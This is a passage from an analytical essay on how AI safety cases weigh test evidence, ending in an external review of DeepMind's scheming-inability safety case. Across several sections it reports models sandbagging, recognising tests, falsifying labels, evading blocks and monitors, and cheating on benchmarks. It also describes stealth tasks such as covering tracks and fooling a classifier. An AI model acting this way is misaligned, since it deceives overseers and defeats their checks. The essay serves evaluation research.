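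- **Fine-tuning.** The testers train a copy of the model on solved tasks of the same kind. If it still fails new ones, poor prompting is an unlikely explanation.
- **Documented iterations.** The testers record each change to the prompts, tools or budget, with the score that followed. Scores of 3, 9, 10 and 10 suggest that this approach is near its limit. Scores of 3, 6, 9 and 12 suggest that the testers stopped too early.

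None of this can prove that a model couldn't score higher. Scores may level off only because the testers ran out of ideas, and a released model has far more users than testers. On some tasks, scores may keep rising up to the largest budget anyone can test. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that the performance of hacking agents rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens (small pieces of text) they process, so each tenfold increase in budget adds about the same amount. If a model solves 3 exercises with a million tokens each and 8 with ten million, it might solve 13 with a hundred million and 18 with a billion. A developer should decide how many tokens the attacker in the risk model could pay for, test up to that budget, and limit the claim to it.

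### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers have observed sandbagging in tests since 2024, when Goemans and colleagues doubted that models could do it. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, concluded that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should answer incorrectly. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research reports that GPT-5 would underperform to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, although it showed deceptive tendencies less often than o3 did. The goals that testers wrote into the model's standing instructions strongly influenced this behavior.

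OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, underperformed when OpenAI instructed it to, and that even monitors built to catch sandbagging did not detect this.

In these cases the model was told to underperform or had a reason to. These results don't show that any model has sandbagged a real release test unprompted. But a developer can no longer argue that models are incapable of sandbagging, so it has to argue that its model would not do it, or that the testers would have brought out any hidden ability anyway.

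A model that is sandbagging may fail easy exercises while solving harder ones of the same kind, or do much worse than its predecessor for no technical reason. Testers can also compare its scores on the same questions with and without a statement that a high score will have consequences. Reading the model's reasoning is more direct, and without it a deliberate failure can look exactly like a real lack of ability. But OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information.

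Fine-tuning is probably the better check because it does not depend on what the model writes. Training that rewards correct answers should make it hard for the model to keep underperforming, though the check would fail if the model resisted the training. The developer can test its methods on a positive control, in which one team trains a copy of the model to hide a known ability and a second team, which doesn't know what the first has done, tries to recover it.

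### How often models recognise a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to have a grader search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses anything the model does not write down. Researchers can also look for patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports results from this method. The news site Forkast gives earlier figures from Apollo Research, and the other figures in the table come from OpenAI's Astra card.

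| Model | Test | Sign of awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests for the Astra release | Written | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | Apollo's tests for the Astra release | Written | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo's tests for the Astra release | Written | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5, an earlier checkpoint | Apollo's tests for the Sol release | Written | 43% |
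| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo's tests for the Sol release | Written | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks at OpenAI | Written | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks at OpenAI | Written | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | Internal | About 29% |

The two figures for GPT-5.5 show why rates from different evaluations are not comparable. Comparing models within one evaluation is more informative. Astra mentioned testing more often than GPT-5.5 in Apollo's tests and more often than Sol in OpenAI's replays.

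A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing so, which would make the rate of written remarks misleadingly low. In Anthropic's turn-by-turn analysis of the Mythos Preview transcripts, internal activity alone indicated awareness in 6.5 per cent of turns, written remarks alone in 0.8 per cent, and both in 0.3 per cent (another 9.4 per cent were unclear). Someone reading only the text would therefore have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness. Anthropic says that awareness is also significant and not always verbalised in its later Mythos 5 model. Transformer, a news site, notes that Astra's true rate may be higher than reported because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did.

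Realistic scenarios should make a model less aware that it is being tested, and replayed chats looked like ordinary use to GPT-5.2. Replays of agents' work are harder to make realistic. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given a real coding session and a replay and had to pick the real one, it chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

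A model can write that a hacking puzzle looks artificial and still try as hard as it can to solve it, in which case its awareness does not harm the result. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It uses "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to show. An automated monitor sorts the cases by reading the model's reasoning, but OpenAI acknowledges that reading the reasoning cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

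One check is to discard the runs in which the model mentioned testing and see whether the result holds. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks and counted serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags, 53 per cent fewer than Sol's 73. Excluding every task on which either model voiced awareness of being tested increased the difference to about 57 per cent. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though awareness that the models did not voice could.

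Researchers can better judge whether a model behaves well because it suspects a test by changing that suspicion directly. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment that suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. Some misbehaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with misuse, and other results changed little. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real criminals. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic thought that test awareness and reasoning about grading had only modest effects on behaviour, but called them trends worth watching.

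Apollo was more cautious about Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days for the evaluation. This seems right, because although Astra clearly behaves better than Sol in that scenario, a safety case depends on how it behaves outside a test.

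Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly thought the targets were fake, the test overstates the danger. That would be a weak defence, though, because models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

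### Training until the tests come out well

A developer that tests a model, trains away the failures and tests again until few remain will always end up with a model that passes, so the pass is partly a result of the procedure. Suppose a flawed model has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the developer tries ten versions, all still flawed. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

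A good test result can be misleading even when it isn't due to luck, because training can teach a model to behave well in the tested situations without changing how it behaves elsewhere. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats test scores and training rewards as versions of the same problem. Both are proxies, and optimising for either can expose the difference between the proxy and what it stands for.

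In 2025, OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but OpenAI warned that the model might also have got better at recognising tests. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt faults partly reassuring because they showed that OpenAI could detect and report misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

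On its own, that reasoning would make every result a cause for concern. METR addresses this by looking at the training as well as the tests, which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A fall in misbehaviour is more credible if the developer can show what it changed and that it did not train the model on the signals its monitors use.

Developers can also test a model on held-out scenarios, which they use neither for training nor for choosing which version to release. OpenAI built two of its tests after Astra's training was complete. In the first, a safety reviewer had just blocked one of the model's commands. Sol tried to get around the block in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In the second, the model encountered a warning or a denied login. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Astra cannot have been trained to fit these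 tests, so the improvement must extend at least somewhat beyond the examples it learned from.

OpenAI also tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) with an attacker model that supplied no training data. This attacker wrote half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests.

Held-out scenarios restore only some of the lost information. If OpenAI trained the next model to reduce that 19 per cent and then ran the same test, the scenarios would no longer be held out. The people who write the held-out tests may also think like those who wrote the training examples. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, add that models train on so much of the internet that they may already have seen supposedly held-out items. A model can also recognise a scenario as a test even if it has never seen that scenario before.

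An outside body could reduce the first three problems by writing scenarios after training ends, keeping them private, and retiring them once the developer has seen the results. Developers can also use red teams that change their methods, rather than a fixed set of scenarios. But a developer that keeps training until a red team finds nothing has selected a model that defeats that red team.

### Three scores for the same model

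METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. When METR measured this for GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

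| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a safety case required a horizon below 50 hours, the model would pass if cheating attempts counted as failures, but fail if they counted as successes or were discarded. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because an attempt that ends in cheating does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes treats stealing the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

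The choice of rule should depend on the safety claim. If the claim is that a model can't do long projects, counting cheating as failure is the least cautious choice. If the danger is hacking, breaking into the test may itself be evidence that the model can hack. A developer should choose the main rule before testing and report the results under all three.

METR considers none of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had to approve the publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

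Closing the loophole and running the task again is better than any of the three rules. Anthropic did this for some results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after an improved detector found 11 unintended solutions by a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents. When the tasks were run again without the leaks, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. Marking all 11 as failures would have understated the model's ability.

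### What transcripts add to scores

Anthropic and METR could correct their scores only because they had looked at how the models got their answers. Kirgis and colleagues give several examples of what a score hides:

- Agents found the flags for hacking exercises in online blogs, so their successes were not evidence of hacking skill.
- A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of a project both score zero.
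- Customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.
- o3 looked for a leaked solution and did not find it, which a score cannot distinguish from an honest failure.

Kirgis and colleagues advise reviewers to decide what they want to learn from the transcripts before reading them. When reviewers are looking for a rare and dangerous action, they should accept many false alarms to miss as few real cases as possible, because people can check the alarms by hand.

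Limited access can restrict the review. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on only two of its three days of testing and could not read Sol's at all. A safety case should therefore state which transcripts the reviewers saw, how many they read, and whether those they read included the model's reasoning.

A reviewer of the forty hacking exercises would start with the 37 failures. Suppose the model refused 12 exercises, a broken tool stopped it on 6, and it tried and failed on the other 19. Only 22 exercises tested its ability, and it solved 3 of them. If it could have solved the other 18, its score would be 21, well above the apprentices' 14. Before citing the score, the developer has to repair the tool and rerun those 18 exercises with a version of the model that does not refuse.

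## Calculating how far good results support the claim

Once the developer has repaired the broken tool, rerun the exercises and read the transcripts, it has to work out how far its good results support the claim. It can calculate an upper limit on how often the model fails if the claim is about behaviour, but for a claim about ability it has to compare how often a safe model and a dangerous one would each produce those results.

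### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose that testers draw 3,000 tasks at random from a model's real use and the model handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. A model that failed more often would handle all 3,000 tasks safely less than one time in 20, so the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent.

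At a million uses a day, a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000 still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million test runs without a failure.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires developers to choose, before testing, the highest failure rate they will tolerate. A threshold of 10 per cent requires only 29 runs without a failure, while 0.1 per cent requires 2,995. If the upper limit on the failure rate comes out above the threshold, the claim is "unresolved", which does not mean the system is safe. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, a single failure in 3,000 runs is enough to cause this, because the upper limit would rise to about 0.16 per cent even though the observed rate would be only 0.03 per cent.

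Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, put the weakness of such evidence another way. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another *n*. One way to get this result is to treat every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before testing. The chance of *m* more clean runs after *n* is then:

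P(*m* more clean runs) = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the chance of another 3,000 without one is 50 per cent, and the chance of getting through a million uses on the first day without one is 0.3 per cent. These figures rest on a pessimistic starting assumption, but a developer that wants to use a more optimistic one needs evidence for it from outside these tests.

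### When the runs are not representative

A failure rate depends on the mix of uses as well as the model, so the calculated limit no longer applies if the mix changes. For example, a model might never fail in short chats, which make up 99 per cent of its uses, but fail one time in five in long sessions as an agent, which make up the other 1 per cent. Testers who sampled only chats would get 3,000 clean runs every time, but the true failure rate would be 0.2 per cent, twice the calculated limit.

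The developer can allow for this if it has estimated how much of real use its catalogue misses. If 1.2 per cent of uses are unlike anything in the tests, and the model might fail in all of them, the limit rises from 0.1 to about 1.3 per cent, or from 1,000 to 13,000 failures a day. Running more of the same tests would hardly reduce this limit, because nearly all of it comes from the gap in coverage.

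Repeated prompts cause a similar problem. A developer could reach 3,000 runs by running each of 30 prompts 100 times. If failures depend mostly on the prompt, the runs are closer to 30 observations than to 3,000, and the limit is nearly 10 per cent.

Attackers keep changing their requests until something works, so a limit on the failure rate is useful mainly for accidents in ordinary use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

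A clean reply shows that the model behaved well once. The same query might still produce a harmful reply one time in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Their method, developed mostly at Anthropic, uses these probabilities to forecast failures in a release much larger than the test:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every query in a small test set.
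2. Take the ten highest, since the most dangerous queries account for much of the risk.
3. Fit a line that relates these probabilities to how rare such queries are, and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

The line is straight only on an unusual scale, −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the elicitation probability. Suppose, as an invented example, that the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. It would be about 2.7 for the most dangerous query in 10,000, a probability of about 1 in 460, and about 1.8 for the most dangerous in 100,000, or about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures.

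Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the single most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. These forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

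The average error for the most dangerous query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 per cent describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even an error that large could be harmless in absolute terms, but a developer should cite forecasts from this method only with a wide margin.

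Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is narrower than harm, because repeatedly sampling full replies takes a lot of compute. In a smaller experiment with full replies, the method correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time.

The largest simulated release was about 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular model handles billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but have not tested it. They drew the test queries and the simulated release queries from the same source, so the forecasts, like the simple limit, need representative queries.

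### How much one reassuring result is worth

The developer of the model that failed the hacking exercises is making a claim about ability, so it needs a different calculation. Suppose that before the test, an expert panel puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20 per cent. A safe model would give a reassuring result 95 per cent of the time (it occasionally solves enough exercises by luck), and a dangerous one would do so 10 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models:

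- 200 are dangerous, and 20 of them give a reassuring result.
- 800 are safe, and 760 of them give a reassuring result.

Of the 780 models with a reassuring result, 20 are dangerous, so the chance of danger falls from 20 to about 2.6 per cent.

Now suppose the exercises are a weak proxy, because they leave out phishing or are so hard that many dangerous models fail them. A dangerous model then gives a reassuring result 50 per cent of the time. Of the 860 models with a reassuring result, 100 are dangerous, so the chance of danger falls only to about 12 per cent. Evaluators could not tell from the scores alone whether the exercises were a weak proxy.

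The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result from a safe model divided by the chance of the same result from a dangerous one. It is 9.5 for the good proxy (95/10) and 1.9 for the weak one (95/50). Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so starting odds of 4 to 1 in favour of safety become 38 to 1 with the good proxy and 7.6 to 1 with the weak one.

A developer should publish the ratio as well as the final probability, because the probability depends on the starting estimate. Barrett and colleagues point out that confidence in a claim may be high only because it was high before anyone looked at the evidence. Someone who starts with a 5 per cent estimate that the model is dangerous will still be 95 per cent sure that it is safe after a test that safe and dangerous models pass equally often. Someone who starts at 50 per cent would drop to about 9.5 per cent with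 the good proxy, and may not want to release the model.

The most important figure is how often a dangerous model would give a reassuring result, and it is also the hardest to obtain. The best source is positive controls, which are models known to have the ability being tested. A developer could run the exercises on 20 of them and count how many seem to lack it. If two do, the estimate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. The final chance of danger could then be from 0.3 to 7.7 per cent. The controls also have to resemble the real danger. If none of them underperforms on purpose, the estimate does not apply to a model that does.

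### Why five test suites may count as one

A developer with five test suites might multiply the probabilities of passing each one, where passing means giving a reassuring result. If a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each suite and the suites are independent, its chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000. A safe model passes all five about 77 per cent of the time, so a full set of passes would cut the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 1 in 310,000.

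The suites are unlikely to be independent. They may share a scaffold, an automated grader or a style that the model recognises as a test. Any of these could let a dangerous model pass all five. The table shows what happens if such a flaw has a given chance of affecting a dangerous model, while the model's overall chance of passing any one suite stays at 10 per cent.

| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance of danger after one pass | Chance of danger after five passes |
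|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 8% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

Even a 1 per cent chance of a shared flaw makes the final probability about 1,000 times as high as a calculation that assumes independence would give. With an 8 per cent chance, the four extra suites add almost nothing. More suites of the same kind would not help, because the shared flaw would affect them too.

Barrett and colleagues use a formula from Bloomfield and Rushby's work that shows when a second piece of evidence is worth having. *C* is the safety claim, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two results:

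P(*C* given *E*₁ and *E*₂) / P(*C* given *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ given *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ given *E*₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second result raises confidence in the claim. It is large when the second result is unlikely given only the first, but likely if the claim is also true. If the second suite always gives the same result as the first, both chances on the right are 1 and confidence does not change.

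The developer should therefore spend its effort on a test that could fail for different reasons from the earlier ones. After one set of automated exercises, a trial with human participants or a fine-tuned copy of the model would add more than another set of exercises, though how much more is hard to say. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, discuss a similar problem with backup components. Independently developed backups almost certainly make a system more reliable, but engineers cannot assume that the backups fail independently and struggle to quantify the benefit.

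### Putting a number on the whole argument

A safety case contains many claims besides the test results, and doubts about them accumulate. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of the cyber inability argument by Goemans and colleagues. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and challenging safety cases.

The example claim is that the company would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. The three stages are detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within the next five, and shutting the model down within one more. Each stage needs evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, such as that a successful shutdown drill represents real conditions. A further side-claim is that the stages follow one another without delay. The claim holds only if all seven of these parts hold.

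Barrett and colleagues used two methods to combine their confidence in each part of the argument. The product method multiplies the probabilities. The sum-of-doubts method adds up each part's chance of being wrong and subtracts the total from 1. With illustrative inputs, such as 60 per cent for detection and 80 per cent for shutdown, the product method gave an overall confidence of about 20 per cent and the sum of doubts gave 0. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each part would need about 99.3 per cent. By the same arithmetic, each part of a 70-part argument would need about 99.93 per cent.

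Only the product method assumes that the claims are independent, although Barrett and colleagues say that both methods do. However the parts are linked, the chance that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. Subtracting that sum from 100 per cent therefore gives a safe lower limit on confidence in the whole claim. The upper limit is the confidence in the weakest part. With these inputs, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent, depending on how the doubts are linked.

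Some parts were easy to quantify. For example, the claim that a model scored below the apprentices follows directly from the score sheet, so its probability is effectively 1. Others resisted:

- **Future decisions.** Somebody has to estimate whether executives would really shut down a profitable product.
- **Novel attacks.** The argument relies on monitoring to catch these. If the monitoring is doubtful, the developer has to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody can describe in advance.
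- **Linked claims.** The same people and budget may support detection, revision and shutdown, so the stages could all fail together.
- **Thoroughness.** Every extra claim lowers the total, so a careful argument can score worse than a careless one. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the figures by hand, which makes the result more subjective.

For the estimates about the future, Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 simulated experts, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The panel estimated the probability of eight defeaters that Goemans and colleagues had listed. Seven of the estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent, including 67 per cent for commercial incentives discouraging a shutdown. The eighth, for a scheming model getting around fine-tuning, was only 19 per cent. Ten repeats gave similar answers, but this shows only that the panel is consistent. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October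 2023, before researchers had observed sandbagging in tests.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers are hard to defend but that producing them improves the argument by forcing the developer to find its weakest claims. Many safety engineers are more sceptical. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantified confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. The numbers are probably most useful for deciding which doubt to tackle first. A developer should not use them to tell its board that the model is "95 per cent safe".

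### Whether tests alone can support high-stakes claims

Black-box testing examines what a system does without using knowledge of how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that methods such as red teaming and random testing "deliver very low confidence", and that trying harder at them will not produce the confidence that critical systems need. Their example is a required failure rate below one in a billion per hour. By the calculation above for clean runs, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

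Aircraft makers rely instead on knowing how their software works and checking it against a specification. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of this checking. The failures that did occur came from requirements that overlooked a hazard. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that testing can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence, and that for AI systems no formal proof can fill this gap as it can for traditional software.

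Developers can reply that an ability is not like a rare mechanical failure, because even an imprecise test can show that a model is far below the dangerous level, and the developer can test again before the gap closes. Google DeepMind uses a rule of this kind, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level.

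This argument is sound only if the margin is large enough. Suppose 14 solved exercises count as dangerous and the alert threshold is 8, which leaves a margin of 6. If scores rise by at most 4 between tests, the margin is wide enough. But if attackers can also get 3 more solutions out of the model than the testers did, the total is 7, which exceeds the margin. The developer therefore needs evidence about how fast models are improving and how fully its testers bring out the model's abilities, and the argument fails if ability jumps suddenly. The margin also shrinks as models improve, and some companies' tests can no longer rule out serious help to novices.

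Margins do not help support a claim that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that had one and recognised the test would behave well in it. If such a model passes 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 95 per cent, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20 to about 19 per cent. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) makes this argument about hidden objectives, early signs of losing control of a system, and limits on catastrophic abilities. It accepts that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims with less serious consequences.

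The paper seems to go too far in extending its argument to catastrophic abilities. If a model fails simple tasks by a wide margin even after fine-tuning, that is evidence that it cannot do harder tasks that depend on them. But the paper is right about hidden objectives, for which developers need other kinds of evidence.

**Evidence from development** can change the starting probability. Feakins and colleagues suggest changing a model's training to limit its ability to help with weapons. If such a change justified starting at 2 per cent instead of 20, the good proxy would bring the chance of danger down to 0.2 per cent instead of 2.6. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that, with prior confidence from analysing a design, *n* hours without failure can support a claim of about 10*n* hours. For example, if engineers are 90 per cent sure that a component has no faults, it has at least a 90 per cent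 chance of running without failing for any length of time. Most of that support comes from the analysis, and nobody can yet analyse a language model well enough to provide it.

**Evidence from inside the model** could distinguish a safe model from one that is pretending to be safe, because it does not depend on how the model chooses to behave. Researchers can already find internal signs that a model suspects it is being tested. But *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* argues that these methods are not mature enough to settle claims about hidden objectives on their own.

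Evidence about the surrounding system would let the developer rely less on the model. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) urges engineers to aim for the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI". One way to do this is to add a guard, a separate component that checks the model's actions as it runs. A guard that blocks any payment above $1,000 without a person's approval is simple enough to verify thoroughly, and it works regardless of why the model attempts the payment. A guard cannot control the use of advice in this way, because a novice who has learned how to attack a water company can act on that knowledge outside the system.

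## An external review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

In 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which contains a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An outside team published a review of that safety case in April 2026. They had to judge the catalogue almost entirely from published documents, as many outside reviewers will.

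### The argument and the tests

The safety case is about scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals). DeepMind does not try to show that Gemini has no such goals. It argues that Gemini could not cause severe harm even if it had them:

1. To cause severe harm, such a model would need both basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough of at least one of these.
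3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names the three threats behind the first premise: sabotage of code, research and people's decisions. DeepMind bases the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

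The catalogue has 11 awareness tests and 5 stealth tests. In a typical awareness test, the model works as an agent on a computer and gets a task that it cannot finish because of a setting in a configuration file. To pass, it has to realise this and change the file. In one stealth test, the model has to spot an opportunity to do something forbidden, do it, and then alter or delete the traces.

The threshold for stealth is how well people do on the same tasks, and the threshold for awareness is a pass rate that DeepMind chose. DeepMind called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and said readers should take the human baselines "with a pinch of salt".

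According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on 8 of the 11 awareness tests across 50 trials, and it had low success rates on 3 of the 5 stealth tests. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, at which the company could no longer rule out that a monitored model was seriously undermining human control.

If the report refers to 50 attempts at each test, 50 failures would show with 95 per cent confidence that the model's true success rate is below about 6 per cent. Whether that is low enough depends on how many chances the model would get once deployed and whether anyone would notice its failures.

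### The review team and its method

Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. They had expertise in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

The team used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, so the team was not neutral about the method. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of people who write their own safety case. Its findings are therefore the strongest objections it could find, and readers still have to decide how much each one matters.

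Each member of the review team first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the team's pooled notes already included many of the problems that the structured analysis later spelled out. If the team had been in closer contact with DeepMind, it could have sent the safety case back at that point and asked for the missing information. Instead, it spent much of its time producing material that DeepMind had not published, including a description of the deployed system, a list of routes to harm and a definition of severe harm.

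### What the tests say about deployment

To judge relevance, the reviewers graded how well the test results supported each claim, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show stealth or awareness on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in deployment.

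The reviewers count the eleven awareness tests as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them follow the configuration-file pattern. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs.

A model that scores 3 out of 11 has failed most of the catalogue, but it may still have succeeded at least once in every kind of test. This would be true if it solved the tests involving the tool, the logs and one configuration file. If all three solved tests involved configuration files, it succeeded in only one kind out of three. A developer should report results by kind of test, because the total doesn't show which of these happened.

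A model could also fail the configuration tests for reasons unrelated to awareness, such as giving up early or using tools badly. Most of the tests last a single session, whereas a deployed model may learn about its circumstances gradually from its instructions, documents it retrieves or a memory that persists between sessions.

The five stealth tests vary more, but the reviewers thought that only two of them were good evidence.

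| Stealth test | What the model has to do | The reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Covering tracks | Do something forbidden and remove the traces | Strong for this suite, because it combines several covert skills |
| Evading a classifier | Word forbidden content so that an automatic monitor misses it | Strong for this suite, because the monitor is active |
| Strategic rule-breaking | Break rules over a long task when it pays to | Limited, because a poor planner would fail too |
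| Oversight pattern | Exploit a pattern in how it is overseen | Weak, because other explanations fit the result about as well |
| Decision sabotage | Steer a person towards a bad decision unnoticed | Weak, because it tests persuasion more than stealth |

The decision test also matters because, in DeepMind's own results, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. Decision sabotage is one of the three threats behind the safety case, so a developer should not let a model's failures on the other tests outweigh this result. A model may not need much stealth to sabotage decisions if persuasion is enough.

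The reviewers also modeled the deployed system as eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. This is somewhat overstated, since the reviewers themselves say that the awareness tests run Gemini as an agent with access to files. But they are right that a result for one arrangement of tools and memory may not hold for another, and DeepMind did not specify which arrangement its claim covers.

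Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence using confirmation theory, the formal study of how far evidence supports a claim, which includes the likelihood ratios discussed earlier. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". The team published grades instead of numbers because any probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap. More precise arithmetic also would not settle the main disagreement, which is about whether the tests resemble deployment.

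### Routes to harm that need little stealth

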